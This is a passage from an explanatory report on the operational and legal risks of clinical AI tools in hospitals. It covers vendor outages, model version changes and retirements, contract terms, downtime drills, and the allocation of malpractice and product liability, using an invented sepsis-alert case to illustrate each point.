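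AI services add their own failures. On 12 February 2026, a change to the Azure OpenAI service stopped Dragon Copilot and DAX Copilot from processing notes. Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026), another copy of the vendor's notices, shows that new notes were being processed normally again almost nine hours after the first notice. Engineers reprocessed the recordings made in between and closed the incident five days after it began. The same day, users had trouble for about an hour logging in to both DAX Copilot and Dragon Medical One, the vendor's older dictation product (IsDown's *746968891 NMS Central Auth* (2026)). A doctor who planned to dictate her notes if the AI failed might have found that both products needed the same log-in service.

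Switching to backup infrastructure doesn't always restore a service. On 28 August 2026, a power failure at a data centre disrupted Dragon Copilot for 7.7 hours. Microsoft moved the service to backup infrastructure, but the problem continued, so Microsoft moved it back once the original site had recovered (IsDown's *Possible DAX/Dragon Copilot Impact* (2026)). Doctors who used the tool outside Epic could record visits but couldn't open the notes. Those who used it inside Epic still received their notes, although the tool's side panel was unavailable at times.

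The trouble can also be local. WashU IT's *Service Outage* (2026) reports that Epic and the imaging software Sectra ran slowly on a hospital network in St Louis in July 2026, and that staff worked on the problem with engineers from the network equipment maker Cisco. This would look much like a fault in Epic itself to a nurse waiting for a chart to open.

### How much downtime to expect

Vendors usually promise availability as a percentage. Suppose an invented tool needs four services, three with 99.9 per cent availability and one with 99.5 per cent. If they fail independently, the tool works only when all four do:

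0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.992

The tool is therefore unavailable for about 0.8 per cent of the year, or 70 of 8,760 hours. The weakest service accounts for about 44 of those hours and each of the others for about nine, so the hospital would gain most by improving the weakest one. At the invented hospital with 1,200 sepsis cases a year, about ten cases would occur during those hours, and a tool with 80 per cent sensitivity would have flagged eight of them.

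The services may not fail independently. If they share a data centre, their outages will overlap, and total downtime could be as low as 44 hours. But overlap makes a backup much less useful. Suppose the hospital has two note-drafting tools, each available 99.5 per cent of the time, and can use either. If they fail independently, both will be down for about 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours). If they always fail together, both will be down for 44 hours a year, and the hospital will have paid for a second tool that provides no protection.

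Long outages are also hard to see in an average. A five-day outage lasts 120 hours and would by itself reduce a year's availability to 98.6 per cent. Contracts often exclude planned maintenance from the availability figure. Hackensack Meridian Health scheduled three hours without Epic on 11 February 2026 and told staff to review their downtime procedures (*3-HOUR EPIC DOWNTIME* (2026)). Four such shutdowns a year would add 12 hours to the 70 hours.

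### Models that change under the same name

A supplier can replace or adjust a language model without changing the screen, the product name or the price, which makes the change harder to notice than an outage. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* notes that clinical teams often cannot reliably detect such changes because they see only the model's inputs and outputs.

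Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) uses this example to argue that reviews of medical AI go wrong when they treat every version of "GPT-4" as one product. The task is not clinical, but Zhang says that answers to medical licensing questions shifted too.

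*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports a similar pattern in a clinical task. In September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, researchers had GPT-4 judge patients' outcomes from follow-up calls. Its overall agreement with the reference judgements, its sensitivity and its specificity all differed between the dates by more than chance would explain. A hospital that had validated the model in September 2023 could not have relied on the same figures in April 2025.

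Developers can avoid some unexpected changes by choosing a fixed version. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explains that a developer on Microsoft's platform can let its software move automatically to the newest default version or keep it on one version until that version is retired. The tool's vendor makes this choice, and the hospital may not know what the vendor chose.

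Vendors eventually retire even fixed model versions. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Microsoft set 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4o on its platform.

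Sixty days' notice gives a hospital very little time to test a new version. The invented triage tool in the section on authorisation limits spent eight weeks in silent mode. If a language-model tool needed the same test, the test would take 56 of the 60 days and leave the committee four days to read the results, even if the vendor passed on the notice and had the new version ready on the first day.

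Published retirement dates can conflict. In June 2026, Microsoft's schedule listed 19 October as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic retired the model on 5 August, and its list of dates also covers Microsoft's platform. Microsoft may have corrected its schedule after June, but anyone who had planned around the October date would have lost nearly 11 weeks. Amazon sets its own dates for models on its Bedrock service, as Google does for one of its two routes.

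Moving to a new model can also remove settings. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject non-default values for temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Suppose a vendor had set a low temperature on Opus 4.5 so that an assistant would draft the same order from the same chart. The vendor could not use that setting on Opus 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends, so the hospital would have to retest the drafts for consistency.

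*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later releases scored higher on average, but scores varied so much within each period that release date was a poor guide to quality. It recommends keeping the model version fixed and retesting before each upgrade. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* advises laboratories to record the exact version they validated and reassess performance after a substantial update.

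Hospitals can check for unannounced changes to a vendor's tool by rerunning a fixed set of test cases. If a change alters 3 per cent of the tool's answers, a set of 100 cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered answer. The hospital should first run the cases several times on an unchanged version, because many language models give slightly different answers each time. It should also keep the cases secret from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the tool to do well on them.

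The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests the more drastic remedy of running an open model on the hospital's own computers. No supplier can then change or retire the model, but the hospital has to buy the hardware, secure it and keep it running at night. This may be reasonable for a large academic centre, but a hospital with two IT staff would probably replace rare supplier failures with more frequent failures of its own.

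### When a government takes a model away

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was an "is-informed letter" addressed only to Anthropic. It covered transfers within the United States as well as exports, and even applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the company disabled both models that day. The department later authorised release to specific partners, and Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

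No effect on a hospital has been documented, possibly because the two models were so new. They had probably been available for only three days before the order, since Anthropic says it will not retire either one before 9 June 2027 and appears to set such dates one year after release. Hardly any hospital could have tested and approved a tool built on them in that time. The order also did not apply to Anthropic's other models.

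A similar order against an older model could do far more damage. Even if the supplier kept the service running for Americans, a hospital might have to block some of its staff, because many US hospitals employ doctors and nurses from abroad. This order also came without the 60 days' notice that precedes a model's retirement.

A hospital can prepare by asking the vendor to keep a second language model ready, preferably from a different company, but the hospital has to test that model too. For the invented order-drafting assistant, pharmacists reviewed 2,000 drafts. At three minutes each, repeating the reviews for the backup would take 100 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat them after each major update to it. The extra testing is probably worth it for a tool that a ward can't work without, but not for one that drafts routine letters.

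### Terms to put in the contract

Hospitals have the most bargaining power before they sign. This table covers the terms that bear on shared vendors, with the objections to expect:

| Term | What to ask for | Why a vendor may resist | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The 31 items from the expiring federal rule, updated for each version | It could help competitors, and it is extra work | Disclosure in confidence |
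| Changes | 90 days' notice, a test copy, and the old version until the hospital approves the new one | Its own model provider may give only 60 days, and old versions cost money to run | Notice within two working days of hearing from the provider |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, versions and settings in a searchable form | Storage costs, and logs may reveal the tool's hidden instructions | The hospital pays for storage and the vendor removes the instructions |
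| Audit | The right to inspect validation and security records | Hundreds of customers might each want an inspection | One independent audit a year that every customer can read |
| Incident sharing | A warning within two days of a serious fault at any customer | Lawsuits, and duties of confidence to other customers | A report that names no hospital or patient |
| Subcontractors | A list of companies beneath the tool, and notice of changes | Commercial secrecy, and frequent changes | Only those that handle patient data or could stop the tool |
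| Exit | Data, logs and settings in a usable format, and six months of continued service | It makes leaving easier | The hospital pays for the extra months |

Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for new model-card contents with every update. An old card is of little use once the vendor has replaced the model it describes.

Some of the objections are reasonable. A vendor can't wait 90 days to close a security hole, so the clause should let it install urgent fixes immediately and send the hospital an explanation and test results afterwards. Even then, the vendor can release the update to a few sites first, which limits the damage from a faulty update like the one CrowdStrike sent to its customers all at once. If five of 100 hospitals get an update a week early and notice a fault during that week, the other 95 avoid it. This protects against crashes and sudden jumps in alerts, but it would not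 have exposed the racial bias in the care-management software, which looked normal to the people using it.

Vendors can also give more notice than they tend to admit. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each model, often many months ahead. A vendor that starts preparing a replacement well before that date doesn't have to leave its customers with only 60 days to prepare.

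The exit clause needs extra care if the vendor has tuned a model on the hospital's records, as Epic did for the four health systems in the sepsis study. The vendor will probably keep the tuned model. The clause should at least let the hospital take its threshold settings, test results and the cases its clinicians labelled, which it would need to test a replacement.

Small hospitals have less power to insist on this. A hospital that gets its record system through a larger organisation may have no contract with the vendor, and the larger organisation may choose the alert thresholds. The small hospital can still ask to see the vendor contract, to receive notices on the same day and to have a vote on settings that affect its patients. Several small hospitals could also give a vendor the same list of demands, which is harder for the vendor to refuse and cheaper to meet.

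If a hospital can negotiate only two of these terms, it should probably choose notice of changes and access to logs. It needs notice to test a new version before it is used in patient care, and logs to find out afterwards what the tool did.

### Practising for the loss of the AI alone

Most downtime plans assume that the whole record system has failed. Hospitals do need that plan, and for longer than many expect. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) advises them to prepare for four weeks or more without life-saving technology. Losing only the AI is a different problem, because every screen still works and nothing tells staff to change how they are working. A hospital should rehearse several kinds of failure:

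| What fails | What still works | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tool alone | The record system, orders and messages | Time until the nurse in charge knows |
| The log-in service | Sessions that are already open | How many staff can still reach charts, and by what route |
| The record system | Monitors, telephones and paper | Time to find each patient's medicines and allergies |
| The network | Equipment that needs no connection | Whether laboratory results reach the ward |

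A hypothetical hospital tests how a 30-bed ward manages without sepsis alerts by hiding them for four hours, starting at 10 p.m., without warning the ward's nurses. To protect patients during the drill, a senior nurse elsewhere watches the hidden scores and calls the ward if any patient's score passes the threshold.

Nobody on the ward notices, because it normally gets about one sepsis alert a day and four hours without one are not unusual. The hospital concludes that it can't rely on staff to detect this failure, so it adds a fictitious patient to the record system, with vital signs that should trigger an alert every hour. If the alert doesn't arrive, the system pages the duty manager. The fictitious patient must stay out of real bed lists and alert counts.

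In a second drill, the duty manager receives the page and tells the wards, and the nurses start scoring vital signs by hand. The hospital times each step and counts how many of the 30 patients have a score after an hour. It runs the drill again at a weekend, when fewer of the staff on duty know the procedure.

A note-drafting tool needs a different exercise, in which doctors finish a clinic without it and the hospital records how late they run. They also need to practise what happens when the service returns. After the February 2026 failure, engineers were still processing recordings the next day, so a doctor who had already typed her own note could have received an AI draft of the same visit. If the two notes give different doses, the next person to open the chart needs to know which is right, so the hospital should decide beforehand that the signed note stands and that somebody deletes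 the late draft.

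## Establishing who is responsible when a patient is harmed

A US patient injured because of a faulty tool can sue the clinician, the hospital, the vendor or all three. Contracts between those parties affect who pays. Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly apply rules that courts developed for doctors and physical products.

### What a patient has to prove

A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice has to show that the clinician owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. AI makes that standard harder to define. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) quotes Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, who says that a doctor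 could look negligent for not using AI and careless for relying on it too heavily.

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a tool without checking it, ignoring an update or leaving a ward short of nurses. There is no settled rule on how much testing is enough. A hospital that did none could defend itself by pointing out that in 2024 a third of hospitals with predictive models did not test most of them, but this defence may be getting weaker. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved a restatement of malpractice law. In the restatement, Medical Economics reports, the institute invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even when customary practice falls short of them.

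In a product liability claim against the vendor, the patient must prove a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. Some US courts have treated software as a service or as information, which exempts it from the strictest product liability rules. Even where software counts as a product, a missed case doesn't prove a defect. A sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60 per cent misses four in ten cases even when it works as the vendor described. In many states the patient also has to show that a safer design was feasible. According to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, opaque models make it hard to establish what caused a clinical error.

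Vendors have further defences. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. Federal law can also override state injury claims about some devices. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a court in Louisiana considered whether this protection extends to devices authorised through De Novo, an FDA route for new kinds of lower-risk device. Many AI devices use the same route, although the case did not involve AI.

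The last route is indemnity, a term under which one party agrees to cover another's losses from claims specified in the contract. It moves money between the hospital and the vendor after a claim, and the patient has no say in it.

### One late diagnosis, traced through every party

This case is invented. A hospital runs a sepsis tool that raises an alert at a score of 20.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
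| Tuesday, 02:00 | The vendor installs version 2.4. It reads temperature from a new field that this hospital leaves empty, and it treats an empty field as a normal temperature |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Release notes reach a shared IT inbox. One line says "temperature source updated". Nobody opens them |
| Wednesday, 22:00 | An assistant records a surgical patient's temperature as 38.9°C and her pulse as 118. The software gives her a score of 17 |
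| Wednesday, 22:10 | Her nurse, who has ten patients instead of the planned six, sees no alert and leaves her until last |
| Thursday, 02:30 | The nurse finds her confused and calls the doctor |
| Thursday, 03:15 | She gets antibiotics. She survives with permanent kidney damage |

Each party can blame another, and different records would settle each allegation:

| Party | Allegation | Record that would support it | Record that would answer it |
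|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | She did not check the vital signs | The chart's access log, and a ward rule to call a doctor at these readings | The staffing roster, and training slides that told nurses to rely on alerts |
| On-call doctor | He came late | The paging log | The same log, if it shows a prompt reply |
| Hospital | It ran an untested version on a short-staffed ward | The tool's authorisation record, the unread email and the roster | Proof that it tests updates and had tried to find more nurses |
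| Sepsis vendor | It released a faulty update with a poor warning | Its test results, and complaints from other customers | Earlier instructions to fill the new field, with the hospital's confirmation |
| Record-system vendor | It failed to send the temperature | The log of data sent to the sepsis tool | The same log, if the data went out as before |

The ward rule is the strongest evidence against the nurse. If it required her to call a doctor about any patient with these readings, the missing alert is only a partial excuse. The roster helps her, because the legal standard is what a careful nurse would have done with ten patients. It also weakens the case of the hospital, which employs her and holds the document. Her interests therefore differ from her employer's, and she may need her own lawyer.

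The hospital had 44 hours between the update and the missed alert. Its log of the software's inputs would show an empty temperature field for every patient from Tuesday morning, so a daily check would have found the fault in time. If the authorisation record required staff to suspend the tool whenever the version changed, the hospital also broke its own rule.

The vendor will argue that it announced the change, but a reader could not learn from "temperature source updated" that alerts may stop. The patient's lawyer could also argue that the software should have reported the missing temperature instead of assuming a normal one. San Diego's COMPOSER labels some doubtful cases "indeterminate", which helps show that a more cautious design was feasible.

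The vendor's contract probably says that clinicians remain responsible for every decision. This argument is reasonable when software displays a recommendation that a doctor can question, but it is much weaker here because the nurse could not review an alert that never appeared.

On the day it learns of a serious injury, the hospital should preserve the evidence by copying the logs, roster, messages and settings, and by asking the vendor in writing to keep both versions of the software. Federal law protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, but not the original chart or the roster.

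### Proving that the fault made a difference

An expert can run version 2.3 on the inputs stored at 22:00. If it gives a score of 26, the update suppressed an alert. The patient still has to show that an alert would have spared her kidneys, which depends on three further steps. Suppose the evidence supports these estimates:

- a 90 per cent chance that a nurse would have answered the alert promptly
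- an 80 per cent chance that a doctor would then have ordered antibiotics promptly
- a 50 per cent chance that antibiotics at that point would have prevented the damage

If each figure assumes that the step before it happened, the chance that the alert would have prevented the injury is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36 per cent. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", so the patient could lose even though the update was clearly faulty. Some states let patients claim for a lost chance instead. If full damages for the injury were $2 million, the patient might receive 36 per cent of that, or $720,000.

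Response-time records from the hospital's own monitoring provide two of these estimates: how often nurses answer alerts and how quickly treatment follows. If staff ignored most alerts, the hospital could argue that one more would have changed nothing, but it would be admitting that the alerts did not work as a safeguard.

A hospital that never tested a tool has to explain why it relied on it, and it lacks its best evidence if the tool was working well. The hospital's lawyers may worry that testing creates evidence against the hospital, and results that show poor sensitivity would certainly hurt a hospital that ignored them.

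### How contracts change who pays

Suppose the patient does prove her case, and the jury awards $2 million. It assigns 45 per cent of the fault to the hospital, 15 per cent to the nurse and 40 per cent to the sepsis vendor. The hospital pays the nurse's share as her employer. Some states also let a patient collect the whole award from one defendant, which then seeks the others' shares. If she collects from the hospital, the contract decides how much it gets back:

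| Contract term | Hospital's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| No term on the subject | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor for all patient claims | $2 million | Nothing |
| Vendor's total liability to the hospital is capped at one year's fees, $200,000 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital for software faults, without a cap | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |

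The hospital is better off in the last row than in the first mainly if the indemnity clause also covers legal costs or lets it recover from the vendor without a second lawsuit. An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, so a hospital buying from a start-up should ask for proof of insurance.

Evidence about hospitals' contracts with vendors is old and limited because the contracts are usually confidential. In *JAMA* in 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses that protected vendors of record systems even when a vendor knew of the fault. They argued that vendors had shifted responsibility to clinicians who could not have found the errors themselves. It is unclear how common such clauses are in contracts for newer AI tools.

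Hospitals and doctors should also check whether their own insurance limits coverage for AI. Srivastava told Medical Economics that The Doctors Company had no exclusion for AI, but that some insurers were adding terms for practices that rely on it heavily. Those terms often limit coverage to uses that FDA has approved, which could exclude the many decision-support tools that FDA does not review.

### What courts have decided

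In 2024 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford published a review of more than 800 US court cases about software in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most involved conventional programs, because courts had seen so little AI. The relevant injury claims concerned faults in software that hospitals used to manage care, clinicians' reliance on wrong software advice, and malfunctions in devices such as surgical robots. Patients struggled to identify a specific design defect. Court records leave out most settlements, so the review can't show how often patients obtained money.

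In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court considered a death after a screening programme for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Another state's court could read a similar licence differently, particularly if the software had failed silently.

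Srivastava said in October 2025 that no documented US malpractice case had centred on AI. AI may still have injured patients. A patient who received antibiotics late may never learn that a sepsis tool was running, and a lawyer who doesn't know about the tool won't ask for its log.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. He was describing AI litigation in general. For hospital tools, the Alabama decision suggests the opposite, and a British and Irish article from 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, also found courts reluctant to hold developers liable.

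Regulators can act even when no patient has been harmed. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which supplied hospitals with software that summarised patients' records, over the company's claims about the software's accuracy. A hospital that relied on a vendor's accuracy claims could cite them in a dispute with that vendor.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

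With so few verdicts, researchers have tested how ordinary people might decide. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* with 1,334 US adults. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and said whether the radiologist was liable. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, quotes most of these figures from the paper, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the one-third figure:

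| What the jurors read about the AI | Found the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the abnormality too, with its false omission rate | About a third | No figure |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, but half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% | No figure |

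The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and the false omission rate is the share of cleared patients who have it. A hospital that has tested a tool on its own patients will have both numbers, so local validation may help its clinicians in court. For example, a low PPV would help a nurse explain why she did not treat a sepsis alert as an emergency.

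A false omission rate can also mislead a jury. In the invented group of 1,000 patients in the first section, 16 of the 813 unflagged patients, or 2 per cent, had sepsis, which makes the absence of an alert look very reassuring. But only 4 per cent of all the patients had sepsis, so a tool that never raised an alert would have a false omission rate of 4 per cent. Jurors should be told the tool's sensitivity as well.

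How a radiologist uses AI also matters to jurors. For *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms whose brain bleed a radiologist missed on a scan. They were 22 percentage points less likely to blame the radiologist if the radiologist had read the scan alone and then again with AI, rather than only once, with AI. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein suggested that reading twice could also safeguard clinical judgement. A hospital that required two readings would have to schedule time for both, because failing to support its own policy would give a patient's lawyer easy evidence.

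Another set of experiments compared accepting AI advice with rejecting it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a woman with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after receiving a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

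| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while US juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side. Among the US public, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German physicians, it raised the rating of the non-standard dose by 0.76 points, but the smaller difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. The US result matches an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

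These results weaken the common fear that the law will punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. The effects were small, though, and every average was above the middle of the scale. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. In all these experiments, people read a short description without hearing opposing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

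The findings could also lead radiologists to order unnecessary tests, for fear that disagreeing with AI will look bad in court. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, so a dismissed finding remains available as evidence. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried about the legal effect of recording whether she had accepted or rejected AI advice. Another said of prescribing, "it's still 100% on me." Recording a brief clinical reason, such as "no fever, normal lactate, recent surgery explains pulse", is probably the best protection, because it shows that the clinician examined the case. Hospitals should ask for similar reasons when clinicians accept high-risk advice, or the form will make agreeing easier than disagreeing.

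*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) looked at what happens when jurors blame the software. In two scenarios, 199 US participants divided fault among the victim, the organisation that deployed an AI system, its user and the system. A third assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, these participants often shifted that blame to the victim and the user.

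If a jury shifts 10 percentage points of fault to a patient with $2 million in losses, her compensation typically falls by $200,000. In many states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. Telling the mock jurors about such a rule rarely changed how they divided the fault. When it did, they tended to justify the change with a new argument unrelated to the rule. A hospital patient would seldom bear much fault for a missed alert, but a nurse uses the software, and jurors could easily shift blame from the software to her.

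### Who should bear responsibility

The American Medical Association (AMA) has pressed for a different division of responsibility. It had already made physician liability one of three priorities for state AI law (AMA, 2024) when it released a more detailed issue brief on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026). The brief gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. It also challenges vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026). According to Vaidya (2026), its central argument is that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how others build and deploy it.

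Two weeks later, according to Bettelheim, the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

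The argument about required use is strong because a doctor who cannot refuse a tool, inspect its inputs or change its threshold has little control over its mistakes. The phrase "as intended" is more troublesome. Most vendors say that a clinician should review the output, so they could argue that any doctor who missed an error had not used the tool as intended. Broad protection from liability could also cover a doctor who signed a dangerous order without reading it. The AMA's proposal would move costs away from the physicians it represents.

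Developers have reasons to leave the final decision with clinicians. They never see the patient, and the hospital chooses the threshold, the staffing and who receives an alert. In the US, decision-support software can also avoid FDA regulation only if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. A developer that had to pay for every missed case might withdraw a tool that saves lives overall. But these reasons do not excuse a faulty update, which only the developer could have prevented before release.

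Some developers accept more responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician, supports making developers of autonomous AI liable for its output and says it has followed this policy for years. The software has a narrow task and makes the whole diagnosis, so the company can estimate its risk much more easily than the vendor of a general ward assistant could.

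Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance because the inner workings of many systems make flaws difficult to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals can do some of this monitoring themselves, though. They can count missed sepsis cases without understanding a model's internal calculations, and only they know how many patients a nurse had. Vendors are better placed to detect a fault that appears at 50 sites at once.

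Academic critics object that clinicians take the blame for systems they do not control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. In 2024 Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor in England, and his colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. Employers and insurers pay most claims, which is the usual reply to this objection, but a nurse can still lose her job or licence after an investigation.

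Clinicians disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful result, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

In the traced case, a practical test of responsibility is who could have prevented the harm with the least effort. The vendor could have made the software report a missing temperature. The hospital could have tested the update or checked its inputs on Tuesday. The nurse could have prevented it only by finding time she may not have had. On those facts, most of the responsibility belongs to the vendor and the hospital, although the nurse's share would grow if the roster showed a quiet night.

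### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, and cannot exclude that liability to an injured person by contract.

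Several provisions would help the patient in the traced case if she were in an EU hospital:

- The vendor remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce after the original sale.
- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption.

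Which law applies depends on the date of the software. If the hospital began using version 2.3 before 9 December, a minor update might leave the product under the old law, but an update that substantially modifies it counts as a new product. Hospitals should therefore record when each tool went into service and ask vendors how they classify major updates.

National negligence law, not the directive, still governs a hospital's liability for poor staffing. But under the directive, a hospital can take on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a tool outside the vendor's control. Retraining the model without the vendor's agreement might have that effect, but changing a threshold within the vendor's instructions probably would not.

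*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes another proposed reform that would have helped patients obtain evidence in fault-based claims involving AI. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so patients have better legal tools against a manufacturer than against a hospital that supervised its software badly.

Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December. If a country is late, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so a hospital should check national law as well as the EU deadline.

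### American laws that shift or cap liability

US states have no equivalent of the directive, but some of their laws affect who pays. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Hospitals and vendors can still dispute the cause or point to another party's fault, and the law does not specify how to divide the cost between them.

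Caps on malpractice damages can influence whom a patient sues. In 2026 California limits compensation for pain and other non-economic harm to $470,000 in a malpractice claim against a health care provider, or $650,000 if the patient died. The cap does not apply to claims against product manufacturers. A patient with severe injuries but little lost income therefore has a strong reason to sue the vendor too, even if the hospital was more at fault.

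Two bills in Congress take opposing approaches to developer liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish model cards and certain design information. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers.

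The RISE Act would give hospitals some of the information they are about to lose when the federal model-card duty ends. In exchange, doctors and hospitals would bear more of the cost of errors. If legislators combined it with the AMA's shield for physicians, the patient in the traced case might be able to recover damages only from the hospital, even for the part of her injury that the vendor's update caused.
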